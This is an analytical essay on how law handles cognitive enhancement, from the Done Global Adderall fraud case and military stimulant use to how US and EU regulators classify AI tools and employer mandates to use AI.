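In November 2025 a jury convicted Ruthia He, the founder of the digital health company Done Global, and David Brody, its clinical president, of conspiring to distribute controlled substances and to commit health care fraud. In July 2026 a court sentenced Ruthia He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each of them $1 million. The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) reports that the case involved more than 37 million Adderall pills.

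The company had spent over $40 million on social media advertisements. Some encouraged people to think they had ADHD when they were inattentive because of age or a lack of structure while working from home. After the first appointment, software automatically sent clinicians refill requests to approve, and some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Brody signed prescriptions for 394,324 pills, an average of about 60 per person, for 6,559 people he had never evaluated, and said a refill took him 30 seconds.

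Bloomberg Law's *Telehealth Founder Seeks Dismissal of Federal ADHD Drug Charges* (2024) reported that Ruthia He's lawyers had argued that the prosecution was novel and failed to show that she intended to sell drugs unlawfully. Brody's lawyer told the reporter Stempel that Brody had devoted his life to patients and to widening access to treatment. The jury evidently did not accept that this explained Done's methods. Prosecutors also indicted the company itself in December 2025, which is unusual.

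Some of Done's customers had bipolar disorder or psychosis, which stimulants can make worse, and others probably did have ADHD. The case is therefore better evidence of how a subscription business can weaken diagnosis than of how many healthy people want enhancement. Prosecutors also said the company had worsened a national shortage of Adderall, which hurt patients elsewhere.

It also shows the limit of doctors' freedom to prescribe off-label. A doctor may prescribe a controlled drug only for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice. A psychiatrist who examines a tired patient and decides to try modafinil can probably meet that test, but a clinician who approves Adderall for a stranger every 30 seconds can't.

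| Conduct | Usual position under US law |
|---|---|
| A doctor examines a patient and prescribes modafinil for an unapproved medical use | Lawful |
| A company tells doctors that modafinil treats fatigue | Unlawful if it makes the drug misbranded, though free speech limits prosecutions |
| A patient gives Adderall to a classmate | A crime |
| A clinician prescribes Adderall without a legitimate medical purpose | A crime |

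The DEA published permanent rules, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), on 2 December. Clinicians will need a special registration to prescribe controlled drugs to patients they have never met in person. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists, can qualify to prescribe Schedule II drugs this way. They must also check state databases for other prescriptions the patient has received. The rules take effect in January 2027, but the pandemic arrangements continue until 15 August.

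Patients have a strong interest in keeping remote care. In *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026), a psychiatrist says that without it, a patient in rural Nevada might face a six-hour drive. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) explains that after public comments, the DEA dropped a plan to limit remote prescriptions to half of a clinician's Schedule II prescriptions. Dropping the limit seems reasonable, since a psychiatrist who works mainly online isn't necessarily careless.

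Dropping a separate registration for telehealth platforms is harder to defend, because managers at Cerebral and Done set the targets, paid the bonuses and designed the refill system. If only clinicians have to register, it is left to prosecutors to deal with such managers after millions of pills have reached patients.

### What medical bodies told doctors

Off-label prescribing is lawful, so a doctor has to decide whether to prescribe modafinil to a healthy patient who asks for it. In 2009 the American Academy of Neurology's ethics committee advised that neurologists may prescribe enhancement drugs to adults but have no duty to. A neurologist can therefore refuse a request, or agree to it after explaining the risks and the weak evidence of benefit.

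The academy took a stricter view of prescribing to children in 2013. It said that doctors could not justify prescribing the drugs to healthy children and adolescents who were too young to decide for themselves, and it advised against prescribing them to older adolescents. A parent may want better marks more than the child does, and nobody knows enough about how long-term use affects a developing brain. These are good reasons for caution, but they don't help a doctor decide whether a restless ten-year-old has ADHD.

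*Pharmacological Human Enhancement* reports that the Italian medical profession's code of ethics first covered enhancement in 2014, allowing doctors to go beyond conventional treatment if they met ethical and clinical criteria. A 2017 revision dealt with cognitive and physical enhancement separately from cosmetic medicine.

Such guidance leaves the decision to someone who knows the patient, which is sensible when the benefit may vary from person to person. But the doctor has no large trial in healthy people to consult, so two careful neurologists could both follow the American advice and give the same patient opposite answers.

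### The European rule for brain stimulation

The EU used a different method for devices that stimulate the brain, regulating them even when they have no medical purpose. Some companies sell headsets that pass a weak electric current through the skull, which they claim improves concentration or speeds up learning. If the law covered only devices with a medical purpose, these companies could avoid it by not mentioning illness in their advertising.

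The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices closes that gap by covering equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity, even if the maker claims no medical purpose. In 2022 the European Commission set detailed requirements for these products and put them in class III, the highest-risk class.

The maker of a medical stimulator has to show that it benefits patients, whereas the maker of a non-medical one has to show that it is safe and performs as claimed. A company that promises better memory would therefore need evidence that its device improves memory, but one that promises only to deliver a mild current could comply with much less evidence. The rule for non-medical stimulators doesn't cover headsets that only record brain activity.

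Even so, the EU rule shows that a regulator can deal with enhancement directly. The EU based the rule on what the device does to the brain and asked for evidence suited to a healthy user, so it can regulate a student's headset without claiming that the student is ill. Rule-makers face a similar choice when they decide whether to classify AI products by their intended purpose or by what they do.

### How well the system worked

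Approving drugs by indication improved the evidence available to patients. It made Cephalon test modafinil in night workers, kept the FDA from endorsing the drug for everyone who felt sleepy, and let European regulators withdraw approval for uses whose risks looked too high. No company can lawfully advertise Adderall as a way for healthy students to get better marks. Strict scheduling also makes amphetamine harder to get than it was when anyone could buy it in an inhaler.

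The system was much worse at stopping companies from finding new patients. Provigil's sales grew almost fivefold while Cephalon was allegedly promoting it off-label, and Done built a large business around a diagnosis. When the law makes access depend on having a condition, a company can sell more by persuading people they have the condition. Enforcement can deter this, but it came years after the promotion began.

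When the FDA decides whether to approve a drug, it weighs the patient's likely benefit against the patient's risk. It doesn't have to consider people who don't take the drug, so it doesn't assess whether the patient's colleagues will feel obliged to take it too, or whether an employer will keep a punishing rota because tablets make it bearable. This omission hardly matters for a cancer drug, but it leaves out one of the main objections to a drug that people take to outwork each other.

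Regulators could have filled part of this gap without approving enhancement. Once they knew that many healthy people were taking modafinil, they could have sought an independent trial in them, funded by a levy on the drug's sales. A positive result might have encouraged more use, but healthy people were already taking the drug without that information, and a finding of little or no benefit would have given doctors a better reason to refuse to prescribe it.

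## Classifying AI tools by purpose and claim

Regulators in the US and the EU now classify most AI tools by the use the maker claims, much as drug regulators classified medicines by the illness a company said they treated. A company can therefore move a chatbot into a different legal category by rewriting the page that advertises it. The EU has started to limit this in a few cases, mostly by looking at what people do with a tool or could foreseeably make it do.

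### How the FDA sorts software

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to affect how the body works. In 2016 Congress removed some software from that definition. Two FDA guidance documents, revised in January 2026, explain which software is excluded. They aren't binding, but they show companies which products the agency intends to pursue.

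The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle. Acceptable claims include improving concentration, problem-solving, decision-making and the capacity to learn, which is most of what healthy people have wanted from Ritalin and modafinil. A company may not claim that its product helps treat an anxiety disorder, but it may say that an app for tracking sleep, work and exercise, "as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with anxiety", a difference few buyers will notice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that software with only general claims isn't a device, while the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk software that mentions a chronic condition in this way.

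The policy excludes brain stimulators that claim to improve memory, because the current could harm the user. But the maker of an ordinary app doesn't have to show the FDA any evidence of benefit, and the FDA warns that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective. A drug company would need trials before it could make the same claims for modafinil.

Different rules apply to software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and software that meets all of them is not a device:

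- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from the body, such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information of the kind clinicians normally discuss, such as symptoms and test results.
- It gives a professional recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

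Software that offers only one option would normally fail the third condition, but since January the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The review condition exists because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias. They may follow bad advice, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Urgency makes this worse, so software for urgent decisions is still regulated as a device. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from regulation, but one that uses the same information to predict a heart attack in the next 24 hours can't.

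However, the company only has to make it possible for doctors to review the advice, so the software still doesn't count as a device if they approve every suggestion unread. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether their design makes this review possible.

The revisions were meant to loosen the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They also note that the agency made substantial changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions Congress never set. Software that gives patients medical recommendations still counts as a device.

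### How the EU sorts AI systems

The EU's AI Act also starts from a system's intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or because its purpose is on a list in the Act. In employment, the list includes filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring staff and helping to decide on promotion or dismissal. In education, it includes deciding admissions, assessing what students have learned and detecting cheating in tests. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, declare how accurate it is and design it so that people can oversee it.

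None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for listed purposes, including employment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A system already on the market when the rules start will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. A tool updated monthly could lose that exemption almost at once, or keep it for years if no single update counts as significant.

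According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, keeping a person in charge doesn't remove a system from the high-risk category, because the person's involvement doesn't change what the system is for. By contrast, the FDA can exempt software because a clinician reviews its advice. The EU AI Act does exempt systems that perform some minor tasks, such as improving work a person has already finished, unless they profile people.

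The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, separately from the products that companies build with them. It regulates systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Makers of these models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers on a very large scale. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how a company that follows the voluntary code should divide up this work, with separate responsibility for overseeing, owning and monitoring risks and for checking that the controls work. A company could do all of this well without finding out whether its model improves its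 users' judgement.

The ban on emotion recognition depends much more on where people use a system. Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited AI that infers people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to software that guesses mood from typed words. It also doesn't stop an airline from using a camera to detect tired pilots, because the Act doesn't count fatigue as an emotion. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly. Under its 2025 guidelines, an employer can't rely on the exception to detect burnout or depression among staff. Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but classifies it as high-risk.

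### One chatbot sold in four ways

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that asks people about their sleep, appetite and mood, and discusses their answers by text. It could sell the same software under four descriptions.

| Description | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that diagnoses depression, for the public | Medical device, which would normally need FDA review before sale | Medical device that needs an outside assessment; high-risk AI duties from 2 August 2028 |
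| Wellbeing support, for the public | No FDA review if the company claims only to help with stress or similar matters | Not a medical device and not normally high-risk |
| An aid to clinicians who treat depression | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Medical device, with the same duties as the diagnostic tool |
| A general assistant | Not normally a device if the company makes no medical claims | Duties on the maker of the model; the assistant may also be high-risk if the company doesn't exclude high-risk uses |

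In the EU, the company must also tell users in all four cases that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

The company has a strong reason to choose the wellbeing description, which avoids review in both places. But if the chatbot told a user that her answers indicated depression, the company could hardly claim it was only helping her manage stress. The description also wouldn't protect a version that analysed users' voices for signs of low mood. In the EU, that version would be classed as high-risk from December 2027 if people used it at home, and an employer who used it on staff would already be breaking the law.

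The US and EU can classify the same clinical tool differently. The FDA gives the example of software that ranks approved treatments for depression using a patient's diagnosis and demographic details. Although the doctor has time to think and knows what information the software used, the FDA still counts the software as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies behind its ranking or identify those that best match the patient. If the company added that information, the software could probably avoid FDA regulation, but it would remain a medical device in the EU.

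The FDA's standard would be harder for a chatbot to meet than for a simple ranking program. A chatbot generates answers from patterns learned from an enormous amount of text, and the sources it cites aren't necessarily what produced the answer. A doctor might read a persuasive explanation and wrongly believe they had reviewed the basis for the recommendation.

### The AI counterpart of off-label use

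Asking a general AI assistant whether a patient is depressed is close to off-label prescribing if its maker never claimed it could be used that way. The doctor is responsible for the decision, as with a drug. Lawyers are also responsible for how they use AI. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

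A general assistant has fewer safeguards in some respects than a drug prescribed off-label. The drug has passed trials for at least one condition, while the assistant may not have passed a clinical trial for anything. Patients in the US also need a prescriber to get modafinil legally, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot whether they are depressed, and no professional is responsible for the reply. But an AI company can do more than a drug company about uses it makes no claims for. It can study what people ask, within the limits of privacy law, and train the assistant to recommend seeing a doctor.

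Responsibility is harder to assign when someone uses a general assistant for hiring in the EU. Suppose a firm with 20 employees asks one to rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the AI company's responsibility would depend largely on how it presents the assistant. If the company describes it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, hiring would count as part of the intended purpose, and the company would be the provider of a high-risk system. Forbidding such use in the terms of service wouldn't change this if the company's advertisements show a manager using the assistant to sort applications.

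If the AI company has excluded hiring clearly and everywhere, the small firm may become the provider, because it has changed the system's purpose. Under the amended law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI company then stops being the provider of that system. Normally it must still share technical documents, disclose known failures and give the new provider access for testing, but these duties don't apply if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

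The 20-person firm could therefore be responsible for assessing a model it can't inspect. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that compliance costs an additional €23,850 to €40,400 for some high-risk systems, which is a lot for a firm that hires twice a year. It would be cheaper for the firm to stop using the assistant for hiring, which may be what lawmakers want, or to keep using it without telling anyone.

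These rules aren't settled. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, which still won't bind the courts. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on when a user becomes a provider. Until those appear, it is unclear whether pasting a few applications into a chatbot is enough to make someone a provider.

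The EU's list covers AI that helps judges research and apply the law, but it mostly leaves out legal advice, such as AI that helps a lawyer advise a client. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to sign a lease has even less protection than a lawyer's client, because they have no lawyer to file a complaint against.

### Regulating claims or regulating uses

Rules on claims are easy to enforce, since an official can read an advertisement without testing the software. They also leave adults free to use a tool as they like. Such rules have already worked against one company that sold cognitive enhancement. In 2016 Lumos Labs, which made the Lumosity brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it lacked good evidence for its claims that the games improved performance at work and school.

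Rules on claims work badly when a company can drop the claim and keep its customers. Cephalon needed sales representatives to persuade doctors that modafinil was a drug for fatigue, but nobody has to tell people that they can ask a chatbot about their health. Such rules also give makers of general assistants a reason to say as little as possible about what their products are good for, which leaves users worse informed.

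Regulating uses avoids that problem, because an employer who ranks applicants with AI has the same duties however the tool was advertised. It also applies the strictest rules to decisions that can leave someone without a job or a university place. But officials can't see what a manager types into a phone, and a list of uses always leaves something out. The Commission has to review the EU's list every year and can add to it, which helps, but the list probably won't keep up with what people try. As the hiring example shows, rules on use can also put the heaviest duties on the people who know least about the model.

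The EU's 2026 amendments took another approach to one kind of harm by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying it never meant people to use its product that way.

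Lawmakers could extend this test to a general assistant that will foreseeably diagnose depression. Even if the company made no medical claim, it would have to take reasonable precautions, such as training the assistant to recognise an emergency. The test would be too broad for all advice, because almost every use of a general assistant is foreseeable, but it makes more sense for a short list of serious harms.

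### Certifying AI advisers

Erler and Müller propose certifying AI advisers, and companies could presumably choose whether to apply. They point to Norway's financial sector, where this has begun. They think even moral advisers could be certified, since universities already examine students in ethics and researchers have standard tests of critical thinking. They also want an adviser to give a detailed justification for each recommendation, though they accept that this may be technically difficult.

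A certificate would help buyers who can't test products, and it could cover a general assistant's legal or financial advice without restricting everything else the assistant does. Certification would be optional, so small companies could still sell uncertified tools. A certifier could also require things that an accuracy test doesn't measure, such as disclosure of any payment from the businesses an adviser recommends.

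But certifying people works partly for reasons that don't apply to software. A financial adviser who passes an examination is still the same person a month later, and can lose their licence and livelihood by cheating a client. An AI model may have seen the examination questions during training, and its maker may replace it a month after it passes. The certificate would have to apply to a specific version and expire when that version changed. It could also do harm if it made users less careful. An AI adviser that gets 90% of test questions right still gets one in ten wrong, and a client who sees an official seal may be less likely to notice the errors.

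### Requiring evidence about users' decisions

None of these approaches shows whether people decide better with the tool. A regulator could require a trial that compares users' decisions with and without it. Such a trial would directly test the FDA's assumption that doctors who can review advice will do so, and would identify products that are accurate on their own but lead users to worse decisions. US policy has been moving the other way. On 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (Sheppard Mullin, *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

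The main objection is cost. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had worsened decisions by 0.2 standard deviations, a company would need about 390 people in each of two groups. If each participant cost €100, one trial would cost about €78,000, and a trial of every monthly update would cost more than €900,000 a year. Large AI companies could afford that easily, but many smaller competitors could not. The results would also arrive late, because by the end of a three-month trial the company would already have replaced the version it was testing.

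A regulator could reduce the cost by requiring a full trial only before the first sale and after a major change, such as a new underlying model. For smaller updates, the company could run the new version on a fixed set of old cases, which costs little because it needs no participants. That check would miss some problems, though. If an update made the tool sound more confident without changing its answers, its score would stay the same while its users became worse at catching its mistakes. The company should also test each update on a few dozen users, which could reveal a large change but might miss a small one.

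US and EU law already let the maker of a regulated AI product get approval for a plan of future changes and then make them without a new assessment each time. A regulator could start by requiring trials for tools that help diagnose patients, choose staff or assess students, where a bad decision hurts someone who never chose to use the tool. For an app that only promises to help its user concentrate, a rule against unsupported claims is probably enough.

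## Setting rules for workplaces

Product law mostly covers what companies may sell, so it leaves open whether an employer may make staff use a lawful product they would rather refuse. The US armed forces have faced that question since at least the Vietnam War, when the Air Force and Navy made amphetamine available to pilots. Because commanders can punish disobedience, the forces were better placed than almost any other employer to make staff take a drug. They made use voluntary, but a pilot could still be worse off for refusing.

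### Go pills and consent

The "go pill", as pilots call it, is a 5 or 10 mg dose of Dexedrine, a brand of d-amphetamine, that keeps them alert for about four hours. Fatigue contributed to 391 of the Air Force's aircraft accidents between 1991 and 2002, according to *Program keeps pilots awake, alert*, an Air Force news report (Elliott, 2003). The Air Force treated the pill as a last resort after sleep, diet and exercise. Only fighter and bomber crews could take it, because commanders could put extra pilots on tankers and transport aircraft.

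The U.S. Navy's *Performance Maintenance During Continuous Flight Operations* (2000), a manual on fatigue, describes how one Air Force squadron used Dexedrine in the 1991 Gulf War. The squadron had fewer pilots than any other F-15 squadron there but flew more hours. Its commander made every pilot carry the tablets on every flight and let each decide whether to take them. He carried them himself throughout the war but took none in the combat zone. His operations officer thought the schedule could have caused five to ten accidents, though there were none, and said the squadron "just had to have" the drugs.

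The commander said the availability of the pills had not led him to set a heavier schedule. He also said that 1.25 pilots per aircraft, about the right number in peacetime, was too few for combat. Nobody ordered these pilots to take amphetamine, but anyone who refused still had to fly a schedule that the operations officer considered dangerous without it. With more pilots per aircraft, they would have been freer to refuse.

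Of the 464 fighter pilots who returned an anonymous survey after the war, 57% had used stimulants at some time. The share ranged from 3% to 96% between units and was higher in those that flew long patrols. Of the users, 58% took the pills occasionally. *NAVY* (2003), a Military.com news item, misreported this as 58% of all Air Force pilots, but occasional users were about 33% of the pilots surveyed. It also reported that Navy pilots had used the pills only three times in two years and otherwise relied on coffee or cola. The pills therefore weren't essential to military flying generally, though the Navy's missions may have been less tiring.

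The Air Force stopped issuing the pills in 1992. Officials later said it did so because the fighting had ended, but ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed* quotes Merrill McPeak, the general who banned them, as saying that people who needed a pill to face something tough were in the wrong business. The Air Force brought the pills back in 1996, under stricter rules, for long bombing missions over the Balkans, according to a January 2003 MSNBC article by Jon Bonné.

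Under those rules, a pilot first tried the drug on the ground so that a flight surgeon (a doctor who looks after aircrew) could check for a bad reaction. The pilot then signed a consent form. The flight surgeon handed out the pills just before a mission and collected any unused ones afterwards.

The Navy used a similar procedure, and its manual reproduces the whole form. Pilots acknowledged that the FDA had not approved Dexedrine for managing fatigue, and that prolonged use at higher doses carried a risk of addiction. They confirmed that the decision was theirs alone and that nobody could punish them for refusing. But they accepted that if they refused when the drug "appears indicated", their commander could declare them unfit to fly that mission.

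A pilot who refused could therefore lose the flight, which is a kind of conditional pressure. This pressure is easy to defend if the pilot is exhausted, because a commander should ground an exhausted pilot anyway. It is much harder to defend if a commander grounds a rested pilot for refusing to carry the pills, or later promotes the colleagues who flew more missions. The form did nothing to prevent such decisions.

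Accounts conflict over whether pilots could refuse the drug in practice. David Beck, a lawyer for a pilot facing charges, said the Air Force routinely pressed pilots to take it and stopped them from flying if they refused, according to a news report reposted on Rave.ca. The Air Force said use was voluntary. Given the wording of the form, both statements could be true. A former captain who flew 30 combat missions in the Gulf War, 27 of them at night, wrote in an opinion piece, also on Rave.ca, that he could have taken go pills but never did. His experience shows that some pilots could refuse, but he flew before the 1996 rules and his missions lasted no more than seven hours.

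### The Tarnak Farm bombing

Beck's client was Major William Umbach. On 17 April 2002 Umbach and Major Harry Schmidt were flying two F-16s back from a ten-hour patrol over Afghanistan. Both had taken Dexedrine before the mission. They saw gunfire below, which came from Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar. A controller told Schmidt to hold fire, but he declared that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb, killing four of the Canadians and wounding eight.

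The two men faced up to 64 years in prison on charges of involuntary manslaughter. At a hearing in Louisiana in January 2003, their lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired their judgement and that nobody had told the pilots about the exercise. The Air Force replied that it had thoroughly tested the pills' effects and that pilots took them voluntarily, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*. Prosecutors said the pilots knew where allied troops were and could have flown away.

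The Los Angeles Times' *Pilots May Not Face Military Trial in Canadians’ Deaths* reported that the hearing officer found enough evidence for a court-martial but recommended lesser sanctions. In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson decided against a court-martial. He reprimanded Umbach for failures of leadership and began disciplinary proceedings against Schmidt, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots*. A year later Carlson found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, fined him nearly $5,700 and reprimanded him for disobeying the instruction to hold fire.

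The case doesn't establish that amphetamine contributed to the deaths, because nobody can know what Schmidt would have done without the pills. Pilots at the end of a ten-hour patrol may misjudge a threat because of fatigue, which the pills were supposed to prevent.

The defence still raised a fair question about responsibility. If a superior presses someone to take a drug and the drug affects a decision, the superior should share the blame. An employee who must use an AI tool could make the same argument after following a bad recommendation. A signed consent form doesn't settle who is responsible if the employee had no realistic way to refuse.

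### Military policy since, and the civilian alternative

The Air Force continued to allow d-amphetamine after Tarnak Farm and later added modafinil. The Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025) reports that all the US services still authorise d-amphetamine for some aviators, only the Air Force lists modafinil, and use is voluntary in every service. The services have no common policy on when pilots may take the drugs.

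The U.S. Air Force's *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020), as revised in 2022, sets out the current procedure. A senior commander must consult a senior doctor before authorising the drugs. Suitable missions include those longer than eight hours for a fighter pilot or 12 hours for a larger crew. Each pilot gives written consent for the ground test and again for the first operational use. The manual describes the drugs as "not a solution for manning shortages".

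Commanders and doctors must also review use at least every six months and identify units that seem to take too much or too little. The check for overuse is sensible. The check for underuse suits a voluntary programme less well, because pilots who are free to refuse can't be using too little. It might uncover a doctor who withholds the pills from people who want them, but it could also encourage a commander to ask why so few pilots are taking them.

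Civilian pilots in the US can't take stimulants to stay awake. The Federal Aviation Administration instead limits their working hours, requires rest periods and restricts how many nights in a row they may fly. It does allow occasional use of some sleeping pills. Officials look for amphetamine in routine drug tests and after fatal accidents, according to Bonné.

Russell Rayman, a former Air Force flight surgeon, told Bonné that nobody can compare an airliner with a warplane over hostile territory, where a pilot may sit strapped in for hours without a replacement. Chuck Sipe, a retired Navy captain who had flown patrols of 10 to 12 hours without drugs, thought people too tired to fly shouldn't take a pill to keep going. Virgil Wooten, a sleep specialist who examined civilian pilots, disagreed with the civilian rules and said he would feel better on a flight to Asia if he knew the crew had access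 to Dexedrine.

Wooten has a point about a crew that is already tired and over the ocean. But an airline can add a pilot or delay the flight, and it would have less reason to do either if its crews could take amphetamine. Banning the drug protects pilots from schedules that depend on it. A ban would help less in combat, where a commander may have no spare pilot and no safe way to wait.

### Whether a tired surgeon could have to take a drug

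A hospital is more like an airline than a fighter squadron, since it can usually call another surgeon or postpone an operation. Still, some surgeons have wondered whether employers might one day require them to take modafinil. Warren and colleagues, writing in the *Journal of Surgical Research* and quoted by Maslen and colleagues, noted that hospitals already make surgeons wash their hands, and called this a warranted form of coercion. Researchers had also suggested that hospitals adopt naps and caffeine for tired junior doctors, and Warren and colleagues asked why other stimulants should be different.

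The argument for a duty to use enhancement is that the patient bears the risk if a tired surgeon makes a mistake. A report by the UK's Academy of Medical Sciences and its partners suggested that people in high-responsibility jobs might come to see enhancement as a moral obligation, or that the public might demand it. Chatham House, a London research institute, also asks whether there could be an ethical obligation to enhance soldiers, since long periods of poor sleep can impair their moral judgement.

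Handwashing is a poor comparison, though. It takes a surgeon a few minutes and prevents infections, whereas modafinil carries medical risks and trials in tired doctors and pilots offer only modest support for it. Maslen and colleagues also distinguish a small, isolated risk from a requirement that leads to dependence, which would restrict a person's freedom far more. This distinction matters for a surgeon who regularly works nights and would need repeated doses.

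Maslen and colleagues think that if a drug turned out to be very safe and effective, employers might legitimately require it in jobs where lives are at stake, including surgery, lorry driving and flying airliners. They point out that no employer now requires staff to take caffeine, which is safer and more familiar than modafinil. An employer who wants to require a drug like modafinil should explain why coffee, a nap or help from a colleague wouldn't be enough.

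Imogen Goold and Hannah Maslen concluded in *Must the Surgeon Take the Pill?* (2014) that the law was unlikely ever to oblige a surgeon to take an enhancement drug. English courts generally ask whether a doctor acted in a way that a responsible body of doctors would accept, and surgeons ordinarily operate without modafinil. A patient would have a stronger complaint against a surgeon who kept operating while exhausted than against one who refused the drug and went home.

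That protection depends partly on what other surgeons do. If most of them took a safe and effective drug before night operations, refusing it would be harder to defend. A professional standard can therefore make voluntary use close to a duty, even if no employer orders it.

In *When the Boss Turns Pusher* (2008), the bioethicist Jacob Appel proposed laws to protect employees from pressure to take enhancement drugs at work. He wanted legislators to act before employers did. The laws would restrict employers without requiring a ban on the drugs, so adults who want to use them could still be allowed to.

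Appel's proposal would work well against a hospital that dismissed a surgeon for refusing modafinil. It would be harder to apply to a law firm that promoted whoever billed the most hours, if those people happened to take the drug, perhaps without the firm's knowledge. Lawmakers who ban pressure to use enhancements have to decide whether rewarding the results counts as pressure, and AI has made that question much more urgent.

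### Orders to use AI

Employers have been far more willing to require AI than drugs. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo that made using AI a "baseline expectation" for all staff. Shopify would add questions about AI to its performance reviews, and teams that wanted more people would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work.

Other companies took similar steps. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Julia Liuson, who led Microsoft's developer division, had told managers that AI was "no longer optional" and that they should consider employees' use of it in performance assessments. In November it reported that Meta would make results achieved with AI a core part of its performance reviews from 2026. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consultancy Accenture was tracking how often some senior staff logged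 in to its AI tools, and that promotion to leadership roles would depend on regular use.

At least one company, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has fired engineers for not using AI tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in an August 2025 podcast that he had given engineers until the end of the week to start using AI coding assistants, then held a Saturday meeting with those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired others who didn't. On paper, pilots who refused amphetamine had more protection than these engineers.

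Employers have a reasonable case for requiring staff to try an AI tool. Staff may not know whether it helps until they have used it for a while, and the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged the effect of AI tools even after using them. A week with an AI assistant also isn't much more demanding than the training employers already require. This argument supports a trial period followed by a decision about which tasks the tool suits, but not the dismissal of someone who tries the tool properly and works better without it.

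Counting log-ins is a poor way to judge how employees use AI. It makes someone who opens the assistant every morning and ignores it look like a keener user than someone who uses it twice a week for difficult problems. Meta's plan to judge results is better in principle, but managers still have to work out how much of a result came from AI. An employee who would have done equally good work without AI should get the same credit in their review.

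Some employers have also changed the workload. In May 2025 The New York Times reported that Amazon software engineers said managers had raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines as AI spread. One said their team was about half its previous size but had to produce roughly the same amount of code. Amazon said it regularly reviewed whether teams had enough staff. A few engineers' accounts don't establish how common the practice is, but a ban on compulsory AI use would not prevent this kind of pressure.

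### A higher target without an order

Suppose a company employs 100 people to write safety reports on lifts, using inspectors' notes and photographs. In an eight-hour day, each person can finish eight reports alone or ten with an AI assistant. The company doesn't require anyone to use the assistant, but it raises the daily target to ten.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports finished in eight hours | 8 | 10 |
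| Share of the new target | 80% | 100% |
| Hours needed for the old target of 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
| Hours needed for the new target of 10 | 10 | 8 |

Anyone who declines the assistant now falls 20% short of the target or works two extra hours a day to meet it. A manager can give that person a bad review for missing the target without mentioning AI. Under the old target, people who used the assistant would have had more than an hour and a half left each day to check their work or go home, but under the new one the company gets all of that time.

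The company could also keep its total output at 800 reports a day and cut its staff from 100 to 80. Staff who decline AI would have good reason to think they would be among the 20 who lose their jobs. Even those who dislike the tool would probably start using it, and the company could then cite the high rate of use as evidence that staff wanted it.

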